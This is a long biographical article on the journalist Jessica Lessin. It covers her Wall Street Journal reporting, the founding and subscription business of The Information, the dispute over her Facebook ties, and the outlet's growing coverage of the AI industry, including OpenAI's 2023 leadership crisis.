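# Jessica Lessin: from Wall Street Journal reporter to founder of The Information

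## Education and eight years at the Wall Street Journal, 2001–2013

Jessica Lessin is an American technology journalist and the founder, chief executive and editor-in-chief of The Information, a subscription news outlet in San Francisco that covers the technology business. She started it in 2013 and has kept full ownership, as Nieman Lab's *The Information’s Jessica Lessin built a newsroom she wanted to work in* (2021) noted. Eleven years later, it had 80 full-time staff and bureaus in San Francisco, New York and Hong Kong, according to her biography, *About Jessica Lessin*. She founded it after leaving the Wall Street Journal, which she had joined straight out of college.

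### School, Harvard and an internship

Lessin, then Jessica Vascellaro, began in journalism in seventh grade, when an English teacher at New Canaan Country School in Connecticut steered her to the school newspaper. Much of what is public about her early years comes from *Inside (The) Information* (2016), a Columbia Journalism Review profile by Merissa Marr, who had known her at the Journal. Lessin entered Harvard in 2001, already set on becoming a journalist, and covered the faculty for the student daily, the Harvard Crimson. She compared the job to covering Congress in the Venture Voice podcast episode *Jessica Lessin of The Information turned her journalism beat into a business*.

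She graduated magna cum laude in 2005 with a degree in history. Her thesis was on Walter Lippmann, the columnist whose *Public Opinion* (1922) questioned how well newspapers can inform a democracy. Facebook started on the same campus while she was a student. She resisted joining until Sam Lessin, her boyfriend and later her husband, persuaded her that she would regret not doing so. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, was a year behind her and became a close friend. The gossip site Gawker criticized her ties to the industry as early as 2008.

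Lessin joined the Journal as an intern in its economics bureau, graduating on a Thursday and starting work the following Monday. As the internship was ending, she sat outside the hiring editor's office every day, hoping for a permanent job. The paper eventually offered her one in its Personal Journal section covering consumer technology, a subject she had not planned to cover.

### The beats

She soon moved from covering consumer technology to covering the industry in San Francisco. Her work included a new beat on start-ups and, in the words of the Venture Voice episode, "what the kids were doing online." She had trouble convincing her editors that companies like Facebook deserved stories because, she says, they did not understand the business models that would later sustain those companies. This is her account from years later, without the editors' side.

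She also wrote often about established companies. The World Economic Forum's *Jessica Lessin*, a short profile, credits her with nearly 1,000 Journal articles over eight years and with regularly breaking news about products, management changes and strategy at Apple, Google, Yahoo, Facebook and Twitter. By the autumn of 2007 she was covering media companies too. Nearly all of this work carries the byline Jessica E. Vascellaro, which she still used in August 2012. She married that September and had changed her byline to Jessica Lessin by December.

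### Malone, Diller and IAC

Her reporting on IAC/InterActiveCorp is the best example of her work on the media beat. IAC owned more than 60 businesses, including Ticketmaster, the Home Shopping Network and the search engine Ask.com. Barry Diller was its chairman and chief executive, and John Malone chaired its largest shareholder, Liberty Media. Judge Stephen Lamb later described the two men's unusual arrangement in a Delaware court opinion. Liberty held 29.9 percent of IAC's equity but 61.7 percent of its votes, because many of its shares carried ten votes each. Diller, however, had an irrevocable proxy to cast those votes for as long as he remained chief executive. The proxy dated from 1995, when federal rules stopped Liberty, then an affiliate of a cable operator, from taking control of the broadcaster that grew into IAC.

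In late October 2007 the Journal published her article on the strain between Diller and Malone. McMaster (2007) summarized it for the news digest Newser in *Media Moguls' 'Marriage' On the Rocks*, writing that their long partnership might be nearing its end and that lackluster business was raising tensions. Both men spoke on the record, and Diller admitted that they had been frustrated with each other at times. In *When Cash Isn’t King*, the finance blogger Felix Salmon, who names her as the author, quotes Malone's comments on IAC's 2005 purchase of Ask.com, which it paid for in stock. Malone said that he would have accepted a higher price to do the deal in cash, and that Diller "is not a financial guy."

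On November 5 IAC announced that it would spin off four businesses as separate companies. The dispute was over Liberty's voting power in them. Liberty would hold about 29.9 percent of the votes in each company if it had a single class of shares, and about 61.7 percent if it copied IAC's two classes. At a board meeting on January 16, 2008, Diller told Malone that he expected to recommend the single class and, if shareholders voted on it, would cast Liberty's own shares in favor. Malone protested and walked out. Both sides sued within days, and Liberty tried to remove Diller from the board.

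Next TV's *Diller*, a report from the five-day trial in March 2008, mentions testimony that an October article in the Journal had enraged Diller. Malone had said in the article that "the hook is set" and that Diller would not be able to spit it out. Diller testified that he sailed and did not fish. Next TV did not name the article's writer, but the newspaper, the month and the interview with Malone all match Lessin's article. The media reporter Peter Kafka was probably referring to this episode when he wrote that she knew the IAC beat so thoroughly that her reporting ended up in the litigation, a remark repeated in Digiday's *How Jessica Lessin used her reporting chops to build The Information*.

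Lessin got the two principals to talk openly about their quarrel three months before it reached court, but it would be a stretch to say that her article shaped the outcome. Lamb (2008) explains in *In re IAC/InterActiveCorp* that Liberty had been looking for a way out of the partnership for some time, and that talks on an asset swap had already failed in early 2007. He decided the contract claims on the wording of the agreements, which gave Liberty no right to block a single-class spin-off. Diller had therefore not breached them, the proxy stood and the attempt to remove him failed. Lamb left the question of the directors' wider duties for later because the board had not yet approved a final plan. Liberty then dropped its appeal and stayed on as a shareholder, according to Next TV's *Malone, Diller Settle Feud Over IAC*.

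### Apple's television plans

Lessin's other long pursuit, which ended less neatly, was the question of whether Apple would build its own television set. Media executives and investors wanted to know the answer. Apple already sold a $99 set-top box, a small device that plays internet video on an ordinary television.

On December 19, 2011, Lessin and Sam Schechner reported that Apple executives, including senior vice president Eddy Cue, had been describing their television plans to several large media companies. According to the report, as quoted in MacDailyNews' *Apple meets with media executives to discuss TV plans, say sources* (2011), Apple was working on its own television that would stream shows and films wirelessly, and Cue's group had outlined ways for Apple's technology to recognize the same user across several devices.

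Philip Elmer-DeWitt (2011), who wrote about Apple for Fortune, argued in *Is Apple’s answer to TV’s big problem hiding in plain sight?* that the story never said Apple was making a full television set. Judging by the sentence MacDailyNews quoted, he was wrong, and a year later he himself described the story as laying out two paths, a set and a better box. But he also noticed that one of the story's unnamed sources said Apple could deliver the new services with technology it already had, including its existing box.

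In August 2012, Lessin and Shalini Ramachandran reported that Apple had begun talks about a set-top box that could carry live television and other content, but had not yet reached a deal with any cable provider. The Next Web's *Apple reportedly focusing efforts on a new set-top box device* (2012) took the story to imply a price in the hundreds of dollars. In December, Lessin returned to the subject of an Apple television set, reporting with Lorraine Luk that the company was testing several designs with suppliers in Asia and might still decide not to go ahead.

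Elmer-DeWitt (2012), in *Anything new in the Wall St. Journal’s Apple TV story?*, pointed out that Peter Misek, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, had reported the supplier tests two days before the Journal's December article. The Journal had also run a pre-Christmas story about Apple and television every year since 2010, and Elmer-DeWitt thought readers were no nearer to knowing which device Apple had chosen.

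Martin Peers, her editor at the time, had doubts too, about the hours if not the subject. "She kept badgering us to stay on the Apple TV story," he told Digiday, and he remembered her as "utterly relentless" about calling him. Apple had released no television set by the time she left the paper. Her stories had described talks and prototypes and hedged about what would come of them, so this does not make them false. But it does show the limits of relying on sources such as the media executives behind the 2011 story, who leaked what Apple had told them. What a company tells people in that position may differ from what it ends up selling.

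### The privacy series

The most decorated work of her Journal years was a team's. In July 2010 the paper opened a series called "What They Know" with an article by Julia Angwin on the tracking of people online. Ashkan Soltani, the technical consultant on many of the stories, built software that crawled websites and recorded the tracking tools it met. Soltani, in *Wall Street Journal’s “What They Know” Series*, lists the main findings:

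- Fifty websites popular with American children and teenagers placed 4,123 tracking tools on a test computer, or about 82 per site. They included cookies, which are small files that let a site or advertiser recognize a browser when it returns.
- Of 101 popular smartphone apps, 56 sent the phone's unique identifying number to other companies without the user's awareness or consent. Forty-seven sent its location, and five passed on age, gender or other personal details.
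- iPhones and Android phones regularly transmitted their own locations to Apple and Google.

The "What They Know" series was not a Pulitzer finalist at its first attempt, which surprised a commentator quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *EPIC Honors Wall Street Journal for “What They Know” Series*. The commentator thought it had every mark of a winner and credited it with prompting government investigations. In 2012 it became a finalist for Explanatory Reporting. The citation from The Pulitzer Prizes praised the staff's "tenacious exploration" of how companies and public officials collect personal data from people's phones and computers without their knowledge and with little oversight. The prize went to David Kocieniewski for a series on how wealthy citizens and corporations avoid taxes, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The board credited the nominated work to "The Wall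 Street Journal Staff" and named no individual reporters. Lessin's own biography likewise describes her as part of the team.

### Who paid for technology news

The tracking industry that the series described existed largely to sell advertising, which also paid for most of the technology news that people read online around 2013. Business Insider, TechCrunch, Gigaom and PandoDaily were all free to read. Under this model, a site's income depends on how many times readers load its pages. If advertisers pay $10 per thousand views, an investigation that takes a reporter three weeks and draws 50,000 readers brings in $500. A rewritten press release with the same audience brings in just as much, and the reporter could have written dozens of those in the same time. Jim VandeHei, a co-founder of the political news outlet Politico, told CJR that most publishers back then wanted "as much traffic as humanly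 possible."

By late 2016 Gigaom had shut down after overextending itself in a race to grow, and the technology site Recode had sold itself to Vox, a larger company. But the business site Quartz, which relied on advertising, sponsorship and events, employed about 100 journalists and was on course for more than $30 million in revenue that year.

Publishers could instead charge readers through a paywall. A metered paywall lets anyone read a certain number of articles free, typically each month, before asking for payment, which keeps some of the casual traffic that advertisers pay for. A hard paywall restricts articles to paying readers, so the publisher gives up most of that traffic and must rely on what subscribers will pay for the journalism.

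Lessin saw this choice from an unusual position because she covered the companies that were changing the economics of journalism. Search engines and social networks were sending publishers many of their readers, and publishers were handing over articles in return. The risk was that readers would get used to going to the platforms, which would also keep the advertising. The Journal was struggling with this loss of control too. Lessin later told Digiday that, in her interviews with media companies, she found too many that were "rushing to give away" their work to Google and Facebook, with little thought for their own long-term business. She said this three years into running a subscription company, so it was also an argument for her own product, but she has held to it since, and in 2024 she made a similar argument about publishers' deals with AI companies.

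### Leaving the Journal

Lessin left partly because of the daily work. She and other beat reporters at the Journal felt pulled in several directions, and the stories that took longest and mattered most were getting less time and emphasis. In the evenings she and Sam Lessin discussed ideas for a better way to fund journalism. Politico interested her most because it had built a loyal audience that was willing to pay. She believed there was room for a similar publication about technology, despite all the free coverage, and in 2013 she resigned from the Journal to start one.

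## Founding The Information on subscriptions, 2013–2022

Lessin officially left the Journal in July 2013. In an essay for The Information ten years after founding it, she recalled that telling her parents about the plan left her curled up in bed, so nauseous from nerves that she thought she had food poisoning. She recruited seven colleagues, and the site opened on December 4, 2013.

### The launch

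Lessin wrote in her opening letter to readers that technology news needed "a reboot." *The Information Launches $399/yr Tech News Site* (Foremski, 2013) quoted her explanation that publications were chasing pageviews and advertising money, so they all covered the latest hot start-up or celebrity chief executive and relied on sensational headlines to stand out. *Ex-WSJ reporter launches tech news site* (Roush, 2013) reported that she wanted to write instead for professionals in technology and in the industries it was upending, whom she considered underserved.

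Two of the first day's stories give an idea of what she meant. Her own was about how Apple helped some apps more than others. It opened with GetGlue, an app people used to share what television shows they were watching. A GetGlue executive had emailed a contact at Apple before an upgrade, the contact had suggested some tweaks, and a few weeks later Apple promoted the app in its store. That afternoon Amir Efrati and Lessin reported on the robotics project of Andy Rubin, who had built up Google's Android phone software. Rubin had confirmed the project the night before, but their story added its undisclosed name, "Replicant," and details of his plans. The Information's archive for that day also includes pieces on Cisco and crowdfunding.

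A subscription cost $399 a year or $39 a month. In a 2013 interview with the American Journalism Review, *‘The Information’ Website Launches; Access is Subscription-Only*, Lessin said she wanted a price for professionals but not one near $1,000, and that Business Insider and Gigaom sold research subscriptions for around $400. She later told CJR that $399 was also close to the price of a full Journal subscription. Jim VandeHei of Politico thought she could have charged $800.

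Lessin started The Information with family money. She would not tell CJR how much, except to say it was not "tens of millions of dollars." Because she kept full ownership, no investor could push her to grow faster or sell, although she did not rule out taking on an investor later.

### How the subscription model worked

To plan the business, Lessin asked six people in technology and finance, from entrepreneurs to hedge fund investors, what coverage they were missing. She chose people who seemed typical of the subscribers she wanted. Based on their answers, she planned to publish exclusive stories and in-depth or data-driven analysis. She left big companies' announcements to other reporters. Kevin Delaney, a former Journal colleague who edited Quartz, told her to look for her first customers among the 1,000 or so people she already knew, then work outward through their friends.

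The site settled at about two stories a day, which it also emailed to subscribers. Lessin's rule was "no aggregation and no B.S.," where aggregation means rewriting news from other outlets. Martin Peers, her old editor at the Journal, had joined her as managing editor. He told Digiday that in seven newspaper jobs he had never seen such insistence that every story be exclusive and specific.

The hard paywall explains the insistence, because few people would pay $399 for news they could get free elsewhere. The Information valued stories that persuaded people to subscribe or renew. In Digiday's *The Information's Jessica Lessin on five years of subscription journalism*, Lessin said that the company looked at how many subscriptions each story brought in and what percentage of subscribers read it. Gruber (2013), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, calculated at the launch that 2,500 subscribers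 would bring in about $1 million a year, and 5,000 about $2 million. He predicted that the model would work and subscribed for one month.

The Information deliberately made one exception to its paywall. Subscribers could send anyone a link to a story, and the recipient could read it in exchange for an email address, which the company could use for marketing. By 2018 Lessin put the total audience at ten times the number of subscribers.

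The subscription also bought access to reporters and other subscribers. Anyone who wanted to comment on an article had to submit a biography and wait for approval. Lessin told Poynter (2016) that she regarded the comments as "first-class content" and planned to put the best of them on the homepage beside the reporting. Subscribers could question reporters on a monthly conference call or in a private Slack group, where reporters also picked up tips.

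Subscriptions also included admission to events, while some competitors charged thousands of dollars a ticket for theirs. The main events were half-day "summits," held on the record twice a year. Companies including Goldman Sachs, Comcast and Alibaba sponsored events but could not appear on stage. The Information therefore had a little income from sponsorship, which mattered more in later years, although Ingram (2016) wrote in *The Founder of The Information on What Media Companies Are Doing Wrong* that the company relied solely on subscribers' fees.

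### Doubts about charging for a new title

Business Insider's *Media Insiders Are Laughing About New Site 'The Information'* (2013) reported on launch day that people in the industry found the price funny, though the article took Lessin's side. There were serious reasons to doubt that readers would pay. The Journal could charge because readers had known it for more than a century. WAN-IFRA, the news publishers' trade association, pointed out that other new ventures had tried similar paywalls and failed. The media analyst Thomas Baekdal told Digiday in early 2015 that the company was asking people for a large sum before they could know whether the articles were worth it.

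Foremski worried that a free site such as Business Insider could buy one subscription, rewrite every scoop and collect the traffic. He also thought Lessin should charge $3,999, because selling an expensive newsletter takes salespeople who are on the phone all day.

Lessin responded to the copying problem by arguing that subscribers and casual readers wanted different things from the same story. One early feature profiled technology executives who were between jobs. Blogs copied the part about Scott Forstall, a well-known former Apple executive, while subscribers told her they valued having the names of 12 people they might recruit. She went further in *The Information’s Jessica Lessin on how she’s scaling an already-expensive subscription product* (Owen, 2016), saying that having big news organizations follow its stories was an important source of growth. She had an interest in saying so,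 but the company was growing by then, and Gigaom, where Mathew Ingram had warned that paywalls are harder for new publications, had closed.

### The Nest investigation

The Information's best-known early investigation was into Nest, a maker of internet-connected thermostats and smoke alarms that Google had bought for $3.2 billion in 2014. Business Insider had already described trouble inside Nest in mid-February 2016, based mostly on complaints from former employees. Greentech Media wrote in *The Most Dramatic Anecdotes From a New Account of Nest’s Internal Struggles* that its own writers had doubted the problems were that serious.

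Reed Albergotti's article, which The Information published that March, ran to about 4,000 words and had much stronger evidence. He had a recording of a staff meeting at which Nest's co-founder Matt Rogers said he was losing sleep over the departure of about 70 of 1,000 employees. The chief executive, Tony Fadell, interrupted to warn against a "victim mentality." Albergotti had also interviewed many current and former employees. Fadell and Rogers spoke to him on the record, as did Greg Duffy, co-founder of Dropcam, a camera company that Nest had bought for $555 million.

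In The Information's *Inside Tony Fadell's Struggle to Build Nest* (2016), Albergotti argued that Fadell's constant demands for new features and redesigns were partly why Nest had released only updates to existing hardware since the Google deal. For example, after Nest bought Dropcam, Duffy wanted to build an outdoor camera, but Fadell insisted on reworking the indoor one first. Fadell expected the rework to take three months and Duffy expected nine, but it took a year. Over three years, 130 engineers had also worked on a wireless hub called Flintstone, which was changed and cancelled so many times that one former employee called it "Tombstone."

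Duffy recalled telling Fadell that he ran Nest "like a tyrant bureaucrat." Albergotti also reported that Fadell blamed an inexperienced Dropcam team, and that another Nest executive credited Fadell's pressure with the creation of Thread, a wireless standard that the engineers had thought insane to attempt.

So many people opened the story that it crashed the site. Gruber (2016) called it "absolutely brutal" and was not sure he had ever read an article like it. Greentech Media concluded that the earlier complaints had been accurate and probably understated. According to Lenzo in *Nest CEO Slammed by Dropcam Founder*, Duffy then published a reply to Fadell's remarks about Dropcam's staff, in which he called selling the company his mistake. Fortune reported Fadell's resignation on June 3. The article was not the only cause, as Nest's products were late and its 2014 sales had already disappointed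 Google.

### Departures and learning to manage

Albergotti, Efrati and Peers had all come from the Journal. Three other early hires, the managing editor Jonathan Weber and the reporters Katie Benner and Eric Newcomer, left within months of each other in the autumn of 2014. This was a heavy loss for a newsroom that had only five people at the start of 2015. Benner later told Digiday that the first office was a single room, borrowed from a college friend of Lessin's, where the staff did everything from copyediting to selling subscriptions.

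Lessin told Digiday in early 2015 that some of the turnover had been "deliberate on our part." By late 2016 she was taking more responsibility. She told CJR that she had had no experience as a chief executive and that this had been the hardest part of the venture. Some employees had struggled with the top-down style she brought from the Journal, and she conceded that she had needed to learn to manage a team. Both explanations could be true, but the second is easier to believe because it is less flattering to her.

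She also changed how she hired. She told Owen that many reporters liked the idea of investigations, but that those who had not already done them were a poorer fit. She came to value a record of difficult stories more than experience covering technology, and hired people who had written about real estate and other subjects.

### Prices, numbers and new ventures

For almost three years The Information sold one product at one price. In October 2016 Lessin added a student subscription at $234 a year and an investor subscription at $10,000. In December 2017 the company added a $199 plan for people aged 30 and under and a $749 plan that guaranteed a place at every event, according to Digiday's *The Information launches new $199 and $749 annual subscription tiers*.

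The investor plan was unlike the others. It offered calls and in-person briefings on things that reporters had learned but not published, and Lessin told Poynter that keeping the group small made the information more valuable. She said that the newsroom would not have to change how it worked. But she was now selling some of what her reporters knew only to people who might trade on it, which is quite different from competing on published stories. By the end of 2017, The Information was focusing less on the plan because so few people wanted it.

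Lessin repeatedly declined to give exact subscriber numbers. The New York Times got a sales forecast from her for a 2020 profile, which Talking Biz News excerpted, and Axios (2022) later obtained a rough subscriber count and a breakdown of revenue. The main public figures are these:

| Date | What it counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Subscribers | "In the low thousands" | Lessin, to Digiday |
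| Late 2016 | Subscribers, excluding $1 trials | More than 10,000 | Lessin, to Digiday |
| 2018 | Share of revenue from all subscriptions | Over 90% | Digiday, after interviewing Lessin |
| 2020 | Sales expected by the end of the year | $20 million | Lessin, in Talking Biz News |
| November 2021 | "Users," meaning paid subscribers plus free newsletter sign-ups | 225,000 | Financial Times, cited by Axios |
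| July 2022 | Paid subscribers | "Well into the tens of thousands" | Lessin, to Axios |

Most of these figures are Lessin's own, and they are not all directly comparable. The 225,000 includes people who paid nothing, so the increase from 10,000 does not measure growth in paying subscribers. The $20 million was a forecast that would require about 50,000 subscribers at the full price, or fewer if companies were paying more for group subscriptions. Axios also reported that subscriptions sold to individuals made up about 85% of revenue in 2022. The 90% for 2018 included company subscriptions as well, so the two percentages do not show a decline.

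Her statements about profit also need careful reading. In August 2016 she told Ingram that the company was cash-flow positive, meaning it took in more cash than it spent, but was "not focused on being profitable right now." In October she told subscribers that it was profitable. Still, the company was growing. Its staff rose from nine in early 2015 to 35 in April 2019, when Lessin told Business Insider (2019) that within ten years she might be spending more on journalism than the Times or the Journal. The staff had passed 40 by January 2021, according to *How The Information gets people to pay for a subscription* (Roush, 2021).

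Lessin started an accelerator in 2017 to teach the subscription business to other news founders. In the first year, The Information invested in five journalists and coached them in return for a small percentage of the new revenue they earned after joining. Nieman Lab reported that by February 2021 the program had mentored a dozen outlets, half of them with at least one female founder. One was Detour Detroit, a local newsletter that combined free articles with a paid membership. Lessin thought reader payments should always be one source of revenue, but she did not insist that everyone copy her hard paywall.

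Her own company's expansion went less evenly. It opened a Hong Kong bureau in 2016. It added coverage of cars and finance, a weekend lifestyle section, a publication on batteries and electric vehicles called The Electric, and a social network for subscribers. Roush (2022) noted in *Plotting The Information’s expansion plans* that former employees told Business Insider an attempt to cover policy in Washington had "sputtered out." Lessin had turned to Wall Street, where about a third of her audience worked. In May 2021 she had set a goal of "hundreds of thousands" of subscribers within a few years, according to Digiday's *The Information staffs up in a push to reach ‘hundreds of thousands’*. The 2022 subscriber count was still well short of that.

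### The dispute over her ties to Facebook

Some subscribers to The Information were also people it covered, including Mark Zuckerberg, who came to the launch party. By then, critics had been questioning Lessin's friendships in the industry for years.

In October 2008 about 20 friends, including Jessica and employees of Facebook and Google, spent a week in northern Cyprus at a house that Sam Lessin's father had built. They posted a video of themselves lip-syncing to Journey's "Don't Stop Believin'" and were mocked, mostly for the timing, because the financial markets were collapsing that week. The Los Angeles Times' *Overanalyzing a Web 2.0 crew's Cyprus vacation* (2008) argued that it was unfair to treat a holiday that adults had planned long before as a symbol of the crash. Gawker's complaint that Jessica was too close to the industry she covered lasted longer.

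Facebook bought Sam Lessin's file-sharing start-up, Drop.io, in 2010 and hired him. He rose to vice president of product, reporting directly to Zuckerberg, who was a groomsman at the Lessins' wedding in 2012. He stayed at Facebook until 2014, so for at least The Information's first weeks, its owner and editor was married to a senior executive at one of the most important companies it covered. He later wrote a weekly column for the site and gave advice, under the joking title of "intern."

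False stories spread widely on Facebook during the 2016 presidential election, and some critics wanted the company to check facts. In *Facebook Shouldn't Fact-Check*, an opinion article published in the New York Times on November 29, Lessin (2016) argued against giving any single company the job of deciding what is true. According to iMediaEthics, a site about journalism ethics, she agreed that Facebook should stop blatant fabrications from spreading, or at least label them. But she objected to its hiring editors to enforce accuracy, because it had a duty to increase advertising revenue, which depended more on engagement than on information.

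Lessin disclosed that her husband had worked at Facebook "for a brief period" and that she had covered the company critically for years. The Times's public editor, Liz Spayd, who examined the paper's own journalism, called the disclosure half-hearted. It left out the friendship with Zuckerberg, the sale of the start-up and Sam Lessin's rank. Spayd (2016) wrote that withholding possible conflicts shortchanges both the writer and the readers. The opinion editor, Jim Dao, conceded that the note could have been more specific but said it had answered the central question of whether there had been a financial relationship.

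Lessin told Spayd that she would have included whatever wording the editors asked for. A representative of The Information later told Digiday that she had submitted a longer disclosure than the Times printed. If so, the editors share the blame. But four years is not a brief period, and the phrase appeared under her name. Gizmodo's *This New York Times Facebook Op-Ed Is a Joke* made the same point but agreed with her about fact-checking. It also objected that hardly anyone was asking Facebook to hire reporters and editors, so she had picked the version of the argument that was easiest to defeat.

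Lessin answered broader questions about independence with a commercial argument. Subscribers know the industry and would not pay for soft coverage, so "you earn respect by being tough, not writing puff pieces," she told CJR. This argument is good for published stories but weaker for stories an editor decides not to pursue, because subscribers will never know what they missed. Lessin was also owner, chief executive and editor-in-chief, so nobody above her could take over decisions about Facebook.

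The outlet's coverage of Facebook partly supports her. In a 2018 letter marking its fifth anniversary, she listed declining engagement on Facebook among the market-moving stories that The Information had reported first. Facebook, which sells advertising against its users' attention, would not have welcomed that story. Her newsroom was also willing to report critically on investors, who were among its best customers. In 2017 it published sexual harassment allegations against a venture capitalist, and his firm shut down.

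The Information's tenth-anniversary count of the 100 articles that brought in the most subscriptions names eight companies that came up often. Google led with 12 articles, and Facebook was not among the eight. The count is less helpful for judging coverage of Facebook, because it measures what made people subscribe, not how hard the reporters looked. Spayd's complaint about the disclosure was justified. There is no comparable evidence that Lessin protected Facebook in the news pages, although the Facebook scoops that she and Digiday single out are about engagement and the purchase of WhatsApp, and neither subject requires the kind of scrutiny of Zuckerberg that Albergotti gave Fadell.

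## How The Information came to cover the AI industry

The Information had always covered large technology companies and the investors who fund start-ups, and in 2023 both turned to AI. By August, AI start-ups had received a quarter of the venture capital invested that year, according to The Information. More than 60% of the companies in the latest group at Y Combinator, a program that trains and funds new companies, were building AI products. Reporters would have written about AI even if they had stayed on their old beats, but Lessin's newsroom also added newsletters, databases and events on the subject.

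### Microsoft and OpenAI

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do anything a person can. In November 2022, the company released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text and computer code.

In January 2023, as Microsoft and OpenAI were completing a large new investment, Lessin, Erin Woo and Aaron Holmes examined the partnership in *Microsoft + OpenAI*. OpenAI's founders had wanted to compete with profitable AI giants such as Google, and had vowed to keep powerful AI out of the hands of monopolies. Altman, who later became chief executive, realized that OpenAI's structure made it harder to raise the money it needed to train its models. Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI's commercial arm also attracted investors including Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global. The Information put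 its last valuation, from 2021, at around $20 billion.

The three reporters asked whether Microsoft and OpenAI could both get what they wanted without the relationship becoming too complicated. The Information has kept returning to this question of money and control. In January 2025, *Why Sam Altman Joined Forces With Larry Ellison* covered OpenAI's $100 billion data center deal with Oracle and its step back from Microsoft. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, by Holmes and Palazzolo, followed the two companies' contract talks.

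Lessin was writing regularly herself at the time. The other articles The Information lists for her from those weeks were columns for The Briefing, a newsletter that comes out five times a week. In one, she asked what was worrying Google's cloud business.

### AI Agenda

On July 24, 2023, The Information launched AI Agenda, a subscriber newsletter that Stephanie Palazzolo writes four times a week. In the first issue, The Information told readers that companies and governments were grappling with how ChatGPT and AI-generated video would shape people's lives, and promised to take them inside the industry.

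The headline story was about growing pressure on OpenAI to respond to Meta. Six days earlier, Meta had released Llama 2, a model that other companies could download and use for free. OpenAI released its next downloadable language model, its first since 2019, in August 2025. The Information shows that by then Palazzolo was tracing the decision to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

Two days after the launch, Palazzolo wrote about a Senate hearing on AI where Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had testified. The headline was about senators' questions about Anthropic's relationship with Google. The 20 issues from August 17 to September 21 were mostly about funding, chips and products. Two dealt mainly with Washington's plans for AI, and Palazzolo was skeptical in both. In August she suggested that AI executives who claimed to share politicians' worries might have another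 agenda. In September her headline called a Senate meeting with Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg a "sideshow."

### Sam Altman's dismissal

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive without warning, but he was back within days. CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) compared the affair to an episode of the satirical television show *Silicon Valley*.

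Between that Friday afternoon and Monday morning, The Information ran ten short reports on the crisis. The main ones were:

| Pacific time | What the report added |
|---|---|
| November 17, 1:00 p.m. | The board had fired Altman because he was not "consistently candid" with it |
| November 17, 7:13 p.m. | OpenAI's leaders had disagreed about AI safety before the dismissal |
| November 17, 9:30 p.m. | Greg Brockman, a co-founder, said the board had fired Altman minutes before announcing it |
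| November 18, 10:58 a.m. | An internal memo blamed a "breakdown in communication," not "malfeasance" |
| November 18, 3:47 p.m. | Investors were trying to get Altman reinstated while he discussed a new AI venture |
| November 20, 12:17 a.m. | Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft |
| November 20, 6:49 a.m. | Staff were threatening to quit unless the board resigned |

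Only the 7:13 p.m. report was about safety. The full article behind it, by Jon Victor, Palazzolo, Anissa Gardizy and Amir Efrati, drew on people with knowledge of the arguments and on a transcript of a staff meeting after the firing. According to The Information, at least two employees at the meeting asked Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member responsible for limiting the harm that OpenAI's technology might do to society, whether the firing amounted to a "coup" or "hostile takeover." Some staff took the question to imply that Sutskever thought Altman was selling the technology too quickly, at the expense of safety. Sutskever answered that the board was doing its duty, a reply that *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023) reproduced from The Information.

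The article established that people inside OpenAI were arguing about safety, but not that this was why the board acted. The next morning's memo about communication fits that explanation poorly. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Altman Ouster Followed Debates Between Altman, Board* (2023) also reported the same day that Altman had clashed with Sutskever and other directors over how fast to develop and sell AI and how to reduce its potential harms.

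A later scoop is harder to assess. The following week The Information reported that OpenAI had made a research breakthrough before the dismissal, and sites including Windows Central repeated it. Two sources told Reuters that staff had written to the board about the discovery and that the letter was one of several grievances behind the firing. A source told The Verge that the board had received no such letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing. *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* noted that the denial relied on one person, and that none of these reports required readers to believe OpenAI had achieved AGI.

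Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey later gave a different account of the role safety played, in a book. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes that account: Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. This suggests that the board's complaint was more about whether it could trust what Altman told it, including about safety, than about the speed of development, which The Information's article had emphasized.

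Lessin wrote about those weeks in her December 8 column. She had received many messages, including one from somebody who couldn't wait for The Information's "read on this one," and her reaction was "Gulp." She and her team then spent two weeks uncovering what had happened and, by her count, published 27 exclusive stories. An exclusive can be minor news, but getting a transcript of a private staff meeting so soon required good sources inside OpenAI.

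### More newsletters and the databases

Victor, one of the four reporters on the safety article, became the lead writer of a second AI newsletter in January 2025. In the first issue of Applied AI, The Information promised to show how businesses were using AI, starting with the future of software engineers. Two more newsletters followed AI's money and its physical infrastructure. The lineup in the spring of 2026, from The Information, included:

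| Newsletter | Running since | Writers | Frequency | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agenda | July 24, 2023 | Stephanie Palazzolo | Four times a week | AI companies, people and research |
| Applied AI | January 7, 2025 | Jon Victor at launch, later credited to staff | Twice a week | How businesses use AI |
| The Information Finance | 2025 or earlier | Ken Brown | Wednesdays | Large investments, especially in AI |
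| AI Infrastructure | Spring 2026 or earlier | Anissa Gardizy and Ann Davis Vaughan | Mondays | Data centers and energy |

That made seven issues a week devoted to AI, before counting the finance newsletter or the AI stories in The Briefing.

The Information also built databases of AI start-ups, chips and data centers. The start-up list, called the Generative AI Database, existed by January 2025, when Akash Pasricha asked founders whose companies had just joined it what they were learning from DeepSeek. He wrote about their answers in Pro Weekly, a newsletter for subscribers to the separate Pro tier.

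A related product, the Generative AI Takeover List, names companies that others might buy. In March 2025 Palazzolo reminded readers that the list had included Moveworks, which ServiceNow had just agreed to buy for $2.85 billion. One correct pick says little about the list's accuracy without knowing how many of the other companies found buyers.

In late 2025, The Information's menu still listed databases on the creator economy, sports rights and former Tesla employees. By the following spring, the site had removed them from the menu but kept all three AI databases.

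### The AI financing forums

The Information's AI events have included an August 2023 talk with Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI developer Cohere, and a December 2025 online summit on getting employees to use AI. Its "Financing the AI Revolution" forums best suit its traditional audience of investors and executives. At the 2025 forum, Hemant Taneja, chief executive of the venture capital firm General Catalyst, described a moment of "peak ambiguity" for AI. Investors there were unsure which start-ups would last.

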